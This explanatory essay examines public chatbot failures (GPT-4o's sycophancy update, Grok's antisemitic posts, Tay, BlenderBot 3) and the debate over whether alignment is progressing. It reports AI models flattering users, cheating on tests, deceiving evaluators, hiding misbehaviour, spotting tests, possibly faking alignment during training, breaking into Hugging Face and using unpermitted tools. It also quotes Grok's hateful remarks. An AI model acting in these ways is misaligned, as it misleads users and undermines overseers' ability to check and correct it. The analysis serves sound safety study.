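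Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. It can occur without a hostile user or offensive language, so a safety classifier looking for slurs would pass "That's such a brave decision" even as a reply to someone about to do something reckless.

### How a reward for approval produces flattery

The update included an extra reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down that users gave ChatGPT's replies. During reinforcement learning, developers can combine several signals into one score. In the simplest version,

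$$R = (1-w)\,r_{\text{main}} + w\,r_{\text{users}}$$

where *r*<sub>main</sub> is the score from the main reward signal, *r*<sub>users</sub> predicts users' approval, and *w* is the weight given to approval. OpenAI has not published its formula or its weights.

Suppose a man in Eastfield asks what the bot thinks of his plan to quit his job and open a café with no savings. An honest reply points out that he couldn't survive a slow first winter, and a flattering one admires his courage. The main reward signal, which takes accuracy and good advice into account, gives the honest reply 1.0 and the flattering reply 0.6. Users' approval runs the other way, with 0.2 for the honest reply and 1.0 for the flattering one. (All of these figures are invented.)

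| Weight on users' approval | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| 40% | 0.68 | 0.76 |

Once the weight passes one third, the flattering reply scores higher overall, and training makes such replies more likely. The main signal still scores the honest reply higher by the same margin, but it now counts for less. OpenAI gave a similar explanation, saying it believed the changes in the update had together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

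Admiring the user earns approval on almost any subject, not just cafés, so a model that is rewarded for it thousands of times learns to do it in general. This can happen without anyone at OpenAI intending it or users asking for it.

The timing of the clicks also favours flattery. The man with the café plan clicks thumbs-up as soon as he reads the reply, months before his savings run out. He sees only one reply, whereas the raters who trained InstructGPT compared several answers to the same request. He might well have preferred the honest answer if he had read it next to the flattering one. In its first statement, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

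Meta filtered out BlenderBot 3 users whose ratings looked hostile or careless. Those filters would do little about sycophancy, because many users sincerely give flattering replies a thumbs-up.

In its longer post, OpenAI gave an "early assessment" that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, might together have made GPT-4o sycophantic. They included training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions, fresher data, and better use of what ChatGPT remembered about a user. OpenAI wrote that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a newsletter article, gives a more definite cause, saying that OpenAI blamed overtraining on the thumbs reactions. OpenAI has not published a test that removes one change at a time, so how much those reactions contributed is unknown.

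### Why OpenAI's tests missed it

OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it, and its automatic tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good. Its safety tests, which could block a launch, mostly concerned malicious users, and a flattering model passes those easily. The company had no launch test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time and its published rules for the model discouraged it.

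OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving a small share of users the new version and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like it, judging by their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between two replies, and how much they used the bot. But OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' approval and then tested it partly on users' approval, so a model that had learned to flatter was likely to do well.

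The only warning came from some of OpenAI's expert testers, who said that the model felt "slightly off", though they worried more about its tone and style than about how readily it agreed with users. OpenAI weighed their impressions against its test results and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a developer puts before every conversation. This quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

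OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as reasons to block a launch, even when it could not measure them precisely. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, let some users try new versions early, and announce even subtle updates. Its promise to give long-term satisfaction more weight than immediate reactions partly brings back the original difficulty, because users may stay satisfied for a long time with a chatbot that encourages their false beliefs.

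OpenAI's post of 2 May is its fullest account of the episode, and no official inquiry into the update itself seems to have followed.

### Grok, July 2025

People can talk privately to Grok, xAI's chatbot, or mention @grok in a post on X (formerly Twitter) and get a public reply. A few days before 8 July 2025, Musk promised users that an update would "significantly" improve Grok's answers, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*.

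On 8 July Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". It also suggested that people with Jewish surnames were more likely to spread hate online, according to ARY News' *xAI apologizes for Grok's offensive posts*. PolitiFact quoted another post that recommended a "total" response on the grounds that half-measures fail. At about 6 p.m. Eastern time the account blamed "an earlier model iteration" and condemned Nazism. X deleted some of the posts, and xAI froze the account that evening but left the private chat open, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*.

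The next day Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too eager to please. xAI apologised late on Friday 11 July. iHeart's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) quotes the company's explanation, which contradicts the account's earlier statement about an old model. xAI blamed an update to code "upstream" of the bot, which it described as "independent of the underlying language model". It said outdated code had been active for 16 hours and had made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones. It also said it had removed the code and reorganised the system.

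In a part of its statement reproduced by Willison (2025), xAI said it had run experiments to find which of Grok's instructions caused the posts, and it blamed three. One described Grok as a bot that tells it like it is and isn't afraid to offend "people who are politically correct". Another told it to understand a post's tone, context and language and reflect them in its reply. The last told it to reply "just like a human" and keep things engaging.

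None of the three instructions mentions Jews or Hitler, but they could still lead to such posts. In a hypothetical thread on X, several people have called everyone from Eastfield a thief, and somebody asks @grok for its opinion. A tuned model with no special instructions would probably say that a town has all kinds of people. If the developer has told it to match the tone of the thread, sound human and not mind giving offence, another insult would follow those instructions best. xAI wrote that the instructions had led Grok to put earlier posts in the thread ahead of "responding responsibly" or refusing, and had reinforced any leanings that users had already triggered, including hate speech.

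Microsoft had listed the copying of a user's tone as a fault in Bing Chat. Two years later xAI's instructions asked for it.

### Grok and Tay

Tay and Grok each posted publicly on the same social network for about 16 hours, and both companies initially put much of the blame on users. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack on Tay, and Musk complained that people had manipulated Grok. Either company could have stopped the worst posts without retraining its bot, by deleting a command in Tay's case and a few lines of text in Grok's.

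However, users had dictated many of Tay's worst posts through its "repeat after me" command, whereas Grok composed its own. A Grok user didn't need to know a trick or type anything vile, because the instructions applied to every reply and Grok could pick up its tone from other people's posts in the thread.

Tuning had no bearing on Tay's command, but it was part of the problem with Grok. Tuning makes a model follow instructions, so a developer's instructions strongly influence its behavior. Grok's instructions were milder than the instruction to be biased in OpenAI's tests of InstructGPT, but they had a similar effect in public.

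The episode is good evidence that a few sentences added at deployment can override acceptable behaviour within hours. It is weaker evidence about how well xAI had tuned the model, because xAI didn't publish the results of its experiments or say how the same model replied to the same threads without the three instructions. xAI said the fault was independent of the language model. That is true of the trigger, but the model still wrote the replies, and a model with stronger training against praising Hitler might have ignored the instructions. Nobody outside xAI can tell how close Grok came to ignoring them.

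xAI seems to have had few checks on such changes. After an earlier dispute about Grok's instructions, Igor Babuschkin of xAI wrote in a post preserved by Willison that an employee had changed the prompt "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. OpenAI's staff argued about the GPT-4o update before releasing it, but xAI has described no comparable review of the three lines. xAI says it noticed the bad replies on the morning of 8 July, hours before it froze the account.

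### Before and after the three instructions

Euronews' *EU Commission talking to X about Grok’s antisemitic comments* (2025) lists, among Grok's posts of 8 July, a claim that the figure of six million Jewish dead was open to doubt because "numbers can be manipulated for political narratives". PolitiFact dates Grok's scepticism about the Holocaust to May, which would put it well before the July update.

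Grok produced vile posts again after the fix. In a French post that became part of a criminal investigation, it wrote that the gas chambers at Auschwitz-Birkenau were for "disinfection with Zyklon B against typhus", a standard claim of Holocaust deniers. The bot later posted that this was wrong and that its reply had been deleted, according to NDTV's *French Prosecutors Seek Charges Against Elon Musk's X Over Child Abuse Content*. The three instructions may well explain why so many vile posts appeared on one day in July, but they can't explain the posts in other months, which may have come from the model, from other instructions or from pages the bot had looked up.

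### The official inquiries into Grok

Two days after the July posts, the European Commission confirmed that it was in touch with X, and Poland's digital minister asked for an investigation under the Digital Services Act, the EU law that requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. IT-Online reports that on 19 September 2025 the Commission sent X a request for information that included questions about the antisemitic posts. The Commission fined X €120 million that December for deceptive design and transparency failures, not for anything Grok had written.

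The European Commission opened a formal investigation of Grok only on 26 January 2026, after users had got it to make sexualised images of real people, including children. The investigation centres on whether X assessed the risks of Grok's functions before adding them to its platform (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports had mentioned Grok. The investigation was still open when she wrote in December 2026.

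The French inquiry deals more directly with the bot's words. Paris prosecutors had been looking into X's algorithms since January 2025, and after new evidence emerged in November they added denial of crimes against humanity to the investigation, according to Reuters' *Why French prosecutors are investigating Elon Musk’s X* (2026). Experts the prosecutors consulted believed that safeguards could have prevented Grok's sexualised images and hate speech. Musk did not appear when the prosecutors summoned him for questioning on 20 April 2026. In May, the prosecutors opened a judicial investigation, which put judges in charge, and asked the judges to place Musk, xAI and X under formal investigation, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026).

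## What the cases share, where they differ, and how far they serve as a baseline

Four of the seven public failures came before ChatGPT's launch and three after. The table compares them. Several of its entries rely on the companies' own statements about their systems.

| Case | Type of system | Likely source of the bad output | Safeguards at the time | Provocation needed | Developer's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
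| Tay, 2016 | Probably part retrieval, with hand-written commands | Users' dictation, and stored or public text | Filtered data, prepared answers on a few subjects | A command for many of the worst tweets, none for others | Took it offline for good |
| Lee Luda, 2020–21 | Retrieval chatbot | Strangers' private messages and a ranking model trained on them | Banned words, a cleaned store of replies | None | Suspended it and rebuilt it |
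| BlenderBot 3, 2022 | Fine-tuned generative chatbot with search | Training text, fine-tuning data or web pages | Safety classifier, banned words, prepared messages | None, but hostile users got more bad replies | Kept it open and collected the conversations |
| Galactica, 2022 | Base model with some test questions mixed into its training | Imitation of papers with no check on facts | Block list, disclaimers | None | Closed the demo but left the model available for download |
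| Bing Chat, 2023 | Early GPT-4 with search, extent of tuning unknown | Long chats, users' tone, web pages | Confidential instructions, otherwise mostly unpublished | Usually a long or personal chat | Shortened the chats |
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Tuned chatbot | Rewards, probably including users' approval | Safety tests, a trial with users, expert testers | None | Restored the previous version |
| Grok, 2025 | Chatbot with new instructions | Instructions to match the tone of a thread, possibly also the model | Mostly unpublished | None if the thread was already hostile | Froze the account and removed the instructions |

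### Patterns and exceptions

Before ChatGPT, the bad output mostly came from repeating or imitating text that other people had written. In the GPT-4o and Grok cases, it came largely from something the developer had added, such as a reward for approval or a few lines of instructions. Tuning teaches a model to do what its developer rewards and requests, so the developer's mistakes are likely to matter more. But the developer also added Tay's "repeat after me" command, and Bing Chat copied the tone of the text it was given, much as a base model does.

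Hostile users were less to blame for these failures than the companies suggested. They caused much of Tay's trouble and raised BlenderBot 3's rate of bad replies, but Luda insulted lesbians when asked an ordinary question, and Galactica invented references for scientists who wanted real ones. GPT-4o flattered people who had only asked for advice. The seven cases don't support the idea that tuned chatbots fail only when provoked.

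In at least five of the seven cases, the developer had prepared for a different fault from the one that embarrassed it. Microsoft expected abuse of Tay but overlooked a command that let strangers dictate its tweets. Scatter Lab and Meta screened for offensive words, but the most damaging replies from Luda, BlenderBot 3 and Galactica often contained none. OpenAI's safety tests of GPT-4o concentrated on malicious users, but the update harmed well-meaning ones. Microsoft and xAI published too little about their checks on Bing Chat and Grok to show whether those cases fit the pattern.

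The companies' responses changed more clearly. Three of the four earlier systems were closed to the public because of their output, while all three later chatbots kept running. The later failures were probably not less serious, since Grok praised Hitler much as Tay had. A more practical reason is that OpenAI could restore the previous week's model and xAI could delete some instructions, whereas Tay and Galactica had no earlier public version to return to. The companies also had strong reasons to keep the products that included the later chatbots. None of the three fixed the immediate problem by retraining the model.

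### What else changed besides tuning

A fair test of tuning would change only the tuning, as OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind tried to do in 2022. The public cases also differed in their models, training data, filters, users and publicity.

The effect of a different audience can be estimated from BlenderBot 3, the only one of the seven whose maker published rates of bad replies. About 29 percent of its replies came in adversarial conversations, where crowdworkers found 2.4 percent inappropriate, and the rest came in standard conversations, where they found 0.59 percent. If only 5 percent of the replies had come in adversarial conversations, the overall rate would have been

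$$0.05 \times 2.4\% + 0.95 \times 0.59\% \approx 0.7\%$$

instead of 1.1 percent, with no change to the model. Even if every hostile user had stayed away, the rate would only have fallen by about half. A move from curious troublemakers to people who want help with their homework could therefore account for a modest improvement, but not for a tenfold one.

Filters can have a much larger effect. If a language model writes a bad reply once in every 100 attempts and a new filter stops nine out of ten, users see one bad reply in 1,000. The chatbot then looks ten times better, even though its language model is as likely as before to write something vile. BlenderBot 3's 1.1 percent covers only replies that got past its filters, so it doesn't show how often the model itself wrote bad replies in public.

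For the other six cases, the public evidence of how often the system failed is mostly screenshots and news reports. These show what a system could do, but the number that circulated depends on how many people were looking for something to share.

Two of the older systems could still provide a baseline. Xu and colleagues released conversations from the BlenderBot 3 demo, with identifying details removed. A researcher could give a current chatbot the start of each conversation, have it write the next reply, and ask crowdworkers to judge both bots' replies by Meta's old instructions. The old bot would still influence the test, since users were responding to what it had said. Galactica's weights are public, so researchers could give it and a tuned model the same requests for references. Tay and the first Luda can't be tested again, because Microsoft never published Tay and Scatter Lab says it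 erased Luda's databases.

### Chatbots missing from the list

The seven systems are on the list because they failed, and a list of failures does not show how common failure was. If companies had launched ten chatbots before ChatGPT and a thousand after it, four early failures and three late ones would mean that the failure rate had dropped from 40 percent to 0.3 percent. If they had launched ten in each period, the rate would barely have changed. (These totals are invented.)

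The list also leaves out systems that the public could never properly test. Google published a paper in 2020 on Meena, a chatbot with about 3 billion parameters, and another in 2022 on LaMDA, which had 137 billion and had been fine-tuned for dialogue. Xu and colleagues note that neither model was released, although Google later let limited groups of people try LaMDA. A wider launch might have produced another scandal before ChatGPT, or a well-behaved chatbot to compare with Tay. Without such systems, the early cases overrepresent companies that were willing to risk a public release.

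Other models were publicly available but unlikely to fail in front of a wide audience. DialoGPT, released in 2019, was trained on 147 million exchanges from Reddit comment threads, so it could plausibly produce offensive replies. But it came as a model for researchers to download, so ordinary users had no website where they could provoke such replies and take screenshots.

Even among chatbots open to the public, withdrawal reflects the company's tolerance as well as the bot's behaviour. In early August 2017 the Chinese company Tencent removed two bots from QQ, its messaging app with more than 800 million users, according to Time's *Chinese Firm Reins in Rogue Chatbots After Unpatriotic Chatter*. One was BabyQ, made by the Beijing company Turing Robot. A test version on Turing Robot's website reportedly answered no when asked whether it loved the Communist Party. The other was Microsoft's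 XiaoIce, called XiaoBing in Chinese. It reportedly said that its "China dream is to go to America", a remark repeated in *Uh Oh* (Darrow, 2017) but known only from screen grabs.

Tencent said that independent companies provided the bots and that the services would resume "after improvements", according to Radio Free Asia's *China's Tencent Takes Down Chatbot After it Criticizes the Ruling Party*. Few companies outside China would have removed a chatbot for either remark. Meta kept BlenderBot 3 online even after it repeated stereotypes about Jews. The two cases mainly show what Tencent and Meta would tolerate, so withdrawals are a poor measure of whether XiaoBing was a worse chatbot than BlenderBot 3.

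The Tencent case also weakens the usual contrast between Tay and XiaoIce. Commentators had explained XiaoIce's success partly by Chinese censorship, which discouraged users from discussing politics with it. Users asked it about politics anyway, and censorship made the consequences of the answers more serious.

### Bad replies at ChatGPT's scale

At the crowdworkers' rate of 1.1 percent, about 30,000 of BlenderBot 3's 2.76 million replies over three and a half months were inappropriate. If a current chatbot were a thousand times better, it would give one inappropriate reply in about 91,000. The thousandfold improvement is a deliberately generous assumption that no published measurement supports.

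By mid-2025 people were sending ChatGPT over 2.5 billion messages a day, according to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. If every message gets one reply, the improved chatbot gives

$$2{,}500{,}000{,}000 \times 0.0011\% = 27{,}500$$

inappropriate replies every day. It would match BlenderBot 3's total for the whole period in a little over 26 hours.

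The figure of 2.5 billion prompts a day is out of date. OpenAI gave it to Axios in 2025, up from 1 billion in December 2024, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI lifts the lid on ChatGPT’s daily prompt count*. Superlines' *Essential ChatGPT Statistics for 2026*, a marketing company's guide, says that OpenAI has not published a newer daily count but that ChatGPT passed a billion weekly users in August 2026. In mid-2025 it had about 700 million, who each sent an average of 3.6 messages a day. At that rate, a billion users would send about 3.6 billion messages a day and receive some 39,000 inappropriate replies. The true volume may be higher, because OpenAI found that people send 50 percent more messages a day six months after signing up than they did at the start.

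The calculation assumes that a rate from one setting applies in another. BlenderBot 3's users were American adults who had come to try out a chatbot and agreed to share their conversations. Many ChatGPT users want help with an email or a piece of code, where there are fewer chances to cause offence. The crowdworkers judged whether replies were inappropriate but did not check them for false statements or flattery. Counting those would raise the total, perhaps by a lot.

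The number of embarrassing replies that reach the press each day is roughly

$$S = N \times r \times s$$

where *N* is the number of replies, *r* is the share that are bad and *s* is the chance that somebody publishes a bad one. Tuning can lower *r*, but it has little to do with the other two. BlenderBot 3 gave about 26,000 replies a day, so ChatGPT's 2.5 billion is roughly 95,000 times as many. To give as few bad replies a day as BlenderBot 3 did, about 290, ChatGPT would need a rate of one in 8.6 million. A steady supply of screenshots is therefore compatible with an enormous improvement. Few screenshots would not prove an improvement either, because people share less as the novelty wears off.

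A rate as low as one in 91,000 is hard to check. If a chatbot gives a bad reply with probability *r*, the chance of finding none in *n* replies is (1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which falls to 5 percent when *n* is about 3/*r*. To be reasonably sure that a chatbot's rate is below one in 91,000, testers would have to read about 273,000 replies without finding a bad one. Meta's crowdworkers read about 6,000 of BlenderBot 3's general replies. If they had found nothing wrong, that would have ruled out only rates above about one in 2,000. An automatic classifier could check far more replies, but it would miss some kinds of bad remark.

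### What the improvement is evidence of

Researchers also disagree about whether improvements in chatbot behavior are evidence that future AI systems can be aligned, meaning made to reliably do what people intend. Some think the progress since GPT-3 shows that alignment is tractable. Others accept that there has been progress but think it is weak evidence about systems more capable than people.

The argument over whether alignment is going well began before most of the later cases. *Is AI alignment on track?* claimed that RLHF was working "better, not worse, as models are getting smarter". Barnett took up the debate over whether Eliezer Yudkowsky and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who had long warned that alignment would be very difficult, should become more hopeful now that GPT-4 seemed to understand human values well. One answer is that a system can understand what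 people value without acting on it. Bing Chat urged a stranger to leave his wife, though its training data presumably included plenty of text about why one shouldn't.

Adrià Garriga-Alonso takes the most hopeful view. He left his job in AI safety in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*. In *Alignment will happen by default. What’s next?* he argues that developers have applied more and more reinforcement learning and the models have simply become better at following developers' intentions.

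One of Garriga-Alonso's examples is an Apollo Research experiment in which a model plays a stock trader and, under pressure from its managers, trades on an illegal tip. When the instructions strongly discouraged such behaviour, it almost disappeared, and when they strongly encouraged it, the model did it nearly every time. He concludes that the model had been trying to guess what its bosses wanted.

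That is encouraging if the people in charge want something decent. Grok's posts about Hitler also followed from instructions, though none of them asked for antisemitism, so a model can follow a developer's words and still stray far from the developer's intentions. Garriga-Alonso also cites research by FAR.AI, which found that larger models are not consistently harder to manipulate unless developers train them for safety. This suggests that size alone is unlikely to explain the improvement in chatbots' behaviour.

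Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, offers more systematic evidence in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). He had been worried in early 2025, when models trained heavily with reinforcement learning were cheating on programming tests and deceiving people in evaluations. Anthropic measures such behaviour with an automatic audit, in which one model receives a scenario, such as an imminent shutdown, and tries to get the model under test to misbehave. Another model judges the result.

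On that measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 did much better than the models Anthropic had released in May, and Claude Opus 4.5 did better still in November. OpenAI's and Google's models improved at around the same time. Leike credits fairly simple additions to the training data. He calls the audit "very imperfect" but the best measure available. Its judge is a language model, so it may fail to recognise some faults.

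Leike says researchers are still working in "easy mode", because people can read and understand what today's models produce. He adds that changing a model's behaviour for the worse is also easy, and that making an "evil version of Claude" would be fairly simple.

Evan Hubinger, also at Anthropic, had published *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) shortly before. He considers most current models "pretty well aligned" and expects developers to manage faults they can easily detect. If alignment required only that, he thinks it would be about as hard as inventing the steam engine. But he thinks the evidence so far doesn't rule out a problem as hard as the Apollo programme. In his view, the main difficulty begins when a system's work is too complicated for people to judge.

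Most of the seven public failures were easy to judge. Anybody could see that Tay and Grok should not praise Hitler, and a library search exposed Galactica's fake references. GPT-4o's flattery comes closest to the problem Hubinger has in mind, because OpenAI relied partly on users' approval to judge the update, and users in the trial liked it. OpenAI still noticed within days, but a subtler bias in the same direction could have lasted much longer.

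Hubinger worries most about training on long tasks in the real world, such as running a business for profit. Such tasks reward a system for gathering resources and influence. A system that developed aims of its own might then behave well during training so that its developers would not change those aims. In early 2024 he put the chance of this becoming a catastrophic problem at 20 to 25 percent. He thinks developers have not yet done much of this training, so a chatbot's politeness doesn't show whether the danger is real.

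Garriga-Alonso anticipated the objection that current models are too weak to reveal the problem. Many of them write out their reasoning before they answer, and he argues that they aren't clever enough to hide a plot there. Since nobody has seen them plotting to take over the world, he asks why they would suddenly start. Hubinger answers that models already sometimes try to hide misbehaviour but do it badly, and that they are getting better at telling when they are being tested. Leike thinks this awareness has had only a minor effect on Anthropic's results. When the company removed a dataset that had made Claude Opus 4.5 more aware of tests, the model also misbehaved less.

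Garriga-Alonso also argues, in a passage quoted by Transformer, that developers "can fail at it many times" and learn from their mistakes. The public cases support this only in part. OpenAI promised launch tests for sycophancy after the GPT-4o update, and Microsoft's later bot Zo refused to discuss subjects that had caused trouble with Tay. But xAI's instructions to Grok repeated a fault that Microsoft had already reported in Bing Chat, which suggests that developers learn less from other companies' mistakes than from their own.

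Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) takes a view between the two camps, arguing that models become more aligned as they become more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. This fits what happens with scale, where the rate of bad replies can fall a thousandfold and their total number can still rise if use grows even more. Similarly, a more obedient system can do more damage on the rare occasions when it goes wrong.

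In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, systems that carry out tasks with software tools, broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* criticised the economist Tyler Cowen for taking comfort from the limited harm, comparing this with judging a hurricane by the light rain at its edge. The comparison is a useful warning against treating a few embarrassing chatbots as a measure of the worst that could happen. But it holds only if the danger will grow, which is part of what the two sides disagree about.

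That September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a new version of its flagship model, before release. According to The Citizen's *OpenAI halts GPT‑6.1 Astra launch over safety flaws*, its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and reporting its work to users. Origo's *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki* (2026) reports that OpenAI had designed the model to work more independently and not give up at obstacles, and that in tests it sometimes tried to use tools it had no permission for. GPT-6 Astra had kept to more of its safety limits than the model before it, but 6.1 was worse than GPT-6 Astra on some measures. OpenAI may still use the underlying model for further training.

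Optimists can point out that OpenAI's own tests caught the problem in time. Hubinger's side can reply that the fault was closely tied to the persistence that made the model more useful. Because OpenAI stopped the release, a history of public failures would miss GPT-6.1 Astra, although its faults were potentially more serious than a rude reply.
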